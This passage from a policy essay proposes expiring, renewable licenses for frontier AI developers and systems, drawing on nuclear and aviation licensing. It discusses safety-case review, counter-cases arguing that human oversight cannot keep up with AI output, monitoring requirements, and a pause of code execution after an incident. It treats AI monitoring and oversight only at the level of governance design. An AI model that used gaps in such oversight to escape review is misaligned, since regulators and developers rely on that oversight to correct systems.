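The workload alone need not be a problem. One round of review by Barrett and colleagues took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. At that rate, a regulator reviewing 20 systems every two years, with three rounds each, would need 240 person-months, or ten full-time reviewers. A real review would probably take longer because there would be more evidence to examine. People with the right skills might also be hard to hire.

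Lee and colleagues want developers to build safety cases from reusable templates. Templates would save time and make cases easier to compare, but a mistaken assumption in one template could end up in many applications, as could an error in the NRC's catalog of aging-management programs.

Barrett and colleagues' method offers some protection. Their reviewers identified routes to severe harm themselves, then wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against relying on the safety case. In one, they argued that DeepMind had relied too much on human oversight, since AI systems can produce more work than people can realistically check. A regulator could require its staff to write at least one new counter-case at each renewal. Staff couldn't copy a counter-case from the application, though they could still write a poor one.

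#### Uncertainty discourages investment

A developer that replaces its models within months needs a long authorization less than utilities needed long licenses in 1954, but it may still hesitate to spend billions of dollars if a regulator could stop its business in two years.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which discusses British policy, argues that most of the economic gains from AI will probably come from using it. Governments could therefore regulate developers and still keep most of the benefit, as long as adoption continued.

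This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an expiry date also creates uncertainty for users. A hospital that had built its records system around the model would need to know whether it could still use the model in 2030. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its tests early and giving customers time to switch if it refused a renewal for non-urgent reasons.

Clear standards could also reduce the uncertainty developers face now. OpenAI said its September 2026 pause in training came at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Licenses that required every developer to pass the same tests would help with that, whether or not the licenses expired.

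### Choosing the terms of the license

#### Model, system or developer

The US Federal Aviation Administration already separates these approvals, issuing one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for a company's right to manufacture copies, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* explains. An AI regulator would have at least three choices.

| The license covers | When the developer releases a new model | Main weakness |
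|---|---|---|
| One model | It needs a new license | The review may ignore tools, safeguards and customers |
| A complete system | It needs approval for the change if the new model goes into that system | The regulator has to decide which smaller changes count |
| The developer | It can rely on its existing license | A careful developer can still produce a dangerous model |

Barrett and colleagues favor looking at the system. They modeled a typical deployment with eleven components, including the model, its memory, its access to tools, the monitors and the people who can shut it down. "Deployment" also needs a definition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it can mean releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain tasks, so the example license would need to list both.

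Licensing developers would be easier to administer because only a few firms build frontier systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes allowing only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky systems. But GPT-6 Astra and the canceled GPT-6.1 Astra came from the same developer within weeks of each other, so approval of the company would be weak evidence that a particular model was ready.

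The most sensible arrangement is probably two approvals. The developer would hold an expiring license covering how it tests and monitors its systems and responds to incidents. Each system would also need its own approval before release and after major changes, and reviewers would examine the systems still in use when the license came up for renewal. Barrett and colleagues lend this some support by arguing that testing a product can't justify deployment without checks on the organization that makes it.

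#### Length of the term

Renewal has to take much less time than the term. If the developer needed three months to prepare an application and the regulator needed two three-month rounds, renewal would take nine months. That would fill most of a one-year term but only three-eighths of a two-year term. A four-year term would leave more time for other work, but more evidence would go out of date.

Some evidence needs to be checked sooner than any of these terms would require. DeepMind gave its safety case a life of about four months. OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The example license could therefore last two years but require new capability tests every four to six months. The NRC's 2026 proposal for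 site permits similarly separates the life of a permit from the life of its evidence.

#### Old or current standards

Current standards are easier to apply to software than to a finished reactor, because a developer can often install a new safeguard for every customer at once. The example license should therefore require an old system to meet current standards for testing, security and monitoring. Meeting them would take resources, as the 20 percent estimate for OpenAI's monitoring shows.

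Some standards would be harder to apply. If a new rule required readable reasoning, a developer might have to retrain an old model or withdraw it. The regulator could accept equally effective protections instead, or let the system run with fewer tools until customers had moved to a newer one. The regulator should make the developer justify the exception, because otherwise the oldest systems could keep the weakest protections.

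#### Scope of the review

A renewal review should start with a list of everything in the safety case that could have gone out of date, such as the tools used in a test, the attacks tried, the monitoring method and the intended customers. The developer would update each item, and the reviewers would examine how the changes affected the case as a whole. Repeating the entire first assessment every two years instead would waste effort on questions whose answers hadn't changed.

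The regulator could leave a subject out of the renewal review if another process dealt with it reliably. For example, it might not need to discuss a jailbreak that the developer had already blocked, though it should look at the overall record. It would need evidence that the other process worked, and should let outsiders challenge that evidence. Otherwise it could exclude a subject from the hearing by relying on oversight that nobody had tested.

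#### While an application is pending

If the license lapsed in January 2030 before the regulator had decided on renewal, the delay could shut down a safe system. If the license stayed in force until the decision, as the Indian Point licenses did under timely renewal, the developer could keep relying on old evidence for years.

AI systems offer more options between these two because a developer can switch off some functions and keep others. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume, Help Net Security reported.

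A developer that applied on time could get a six-month extension from the regulator for its existing customers and uses if it first repeated the capability tests. If the developer still hadn't supplied the necessary evidence after six months, the riskiest functions would stop. In the example, the model could still suggest code but could not run it or use the web. If the regulator caused the delay, it could extend the period, but it would have to publish its reasons and the latest test results each time.
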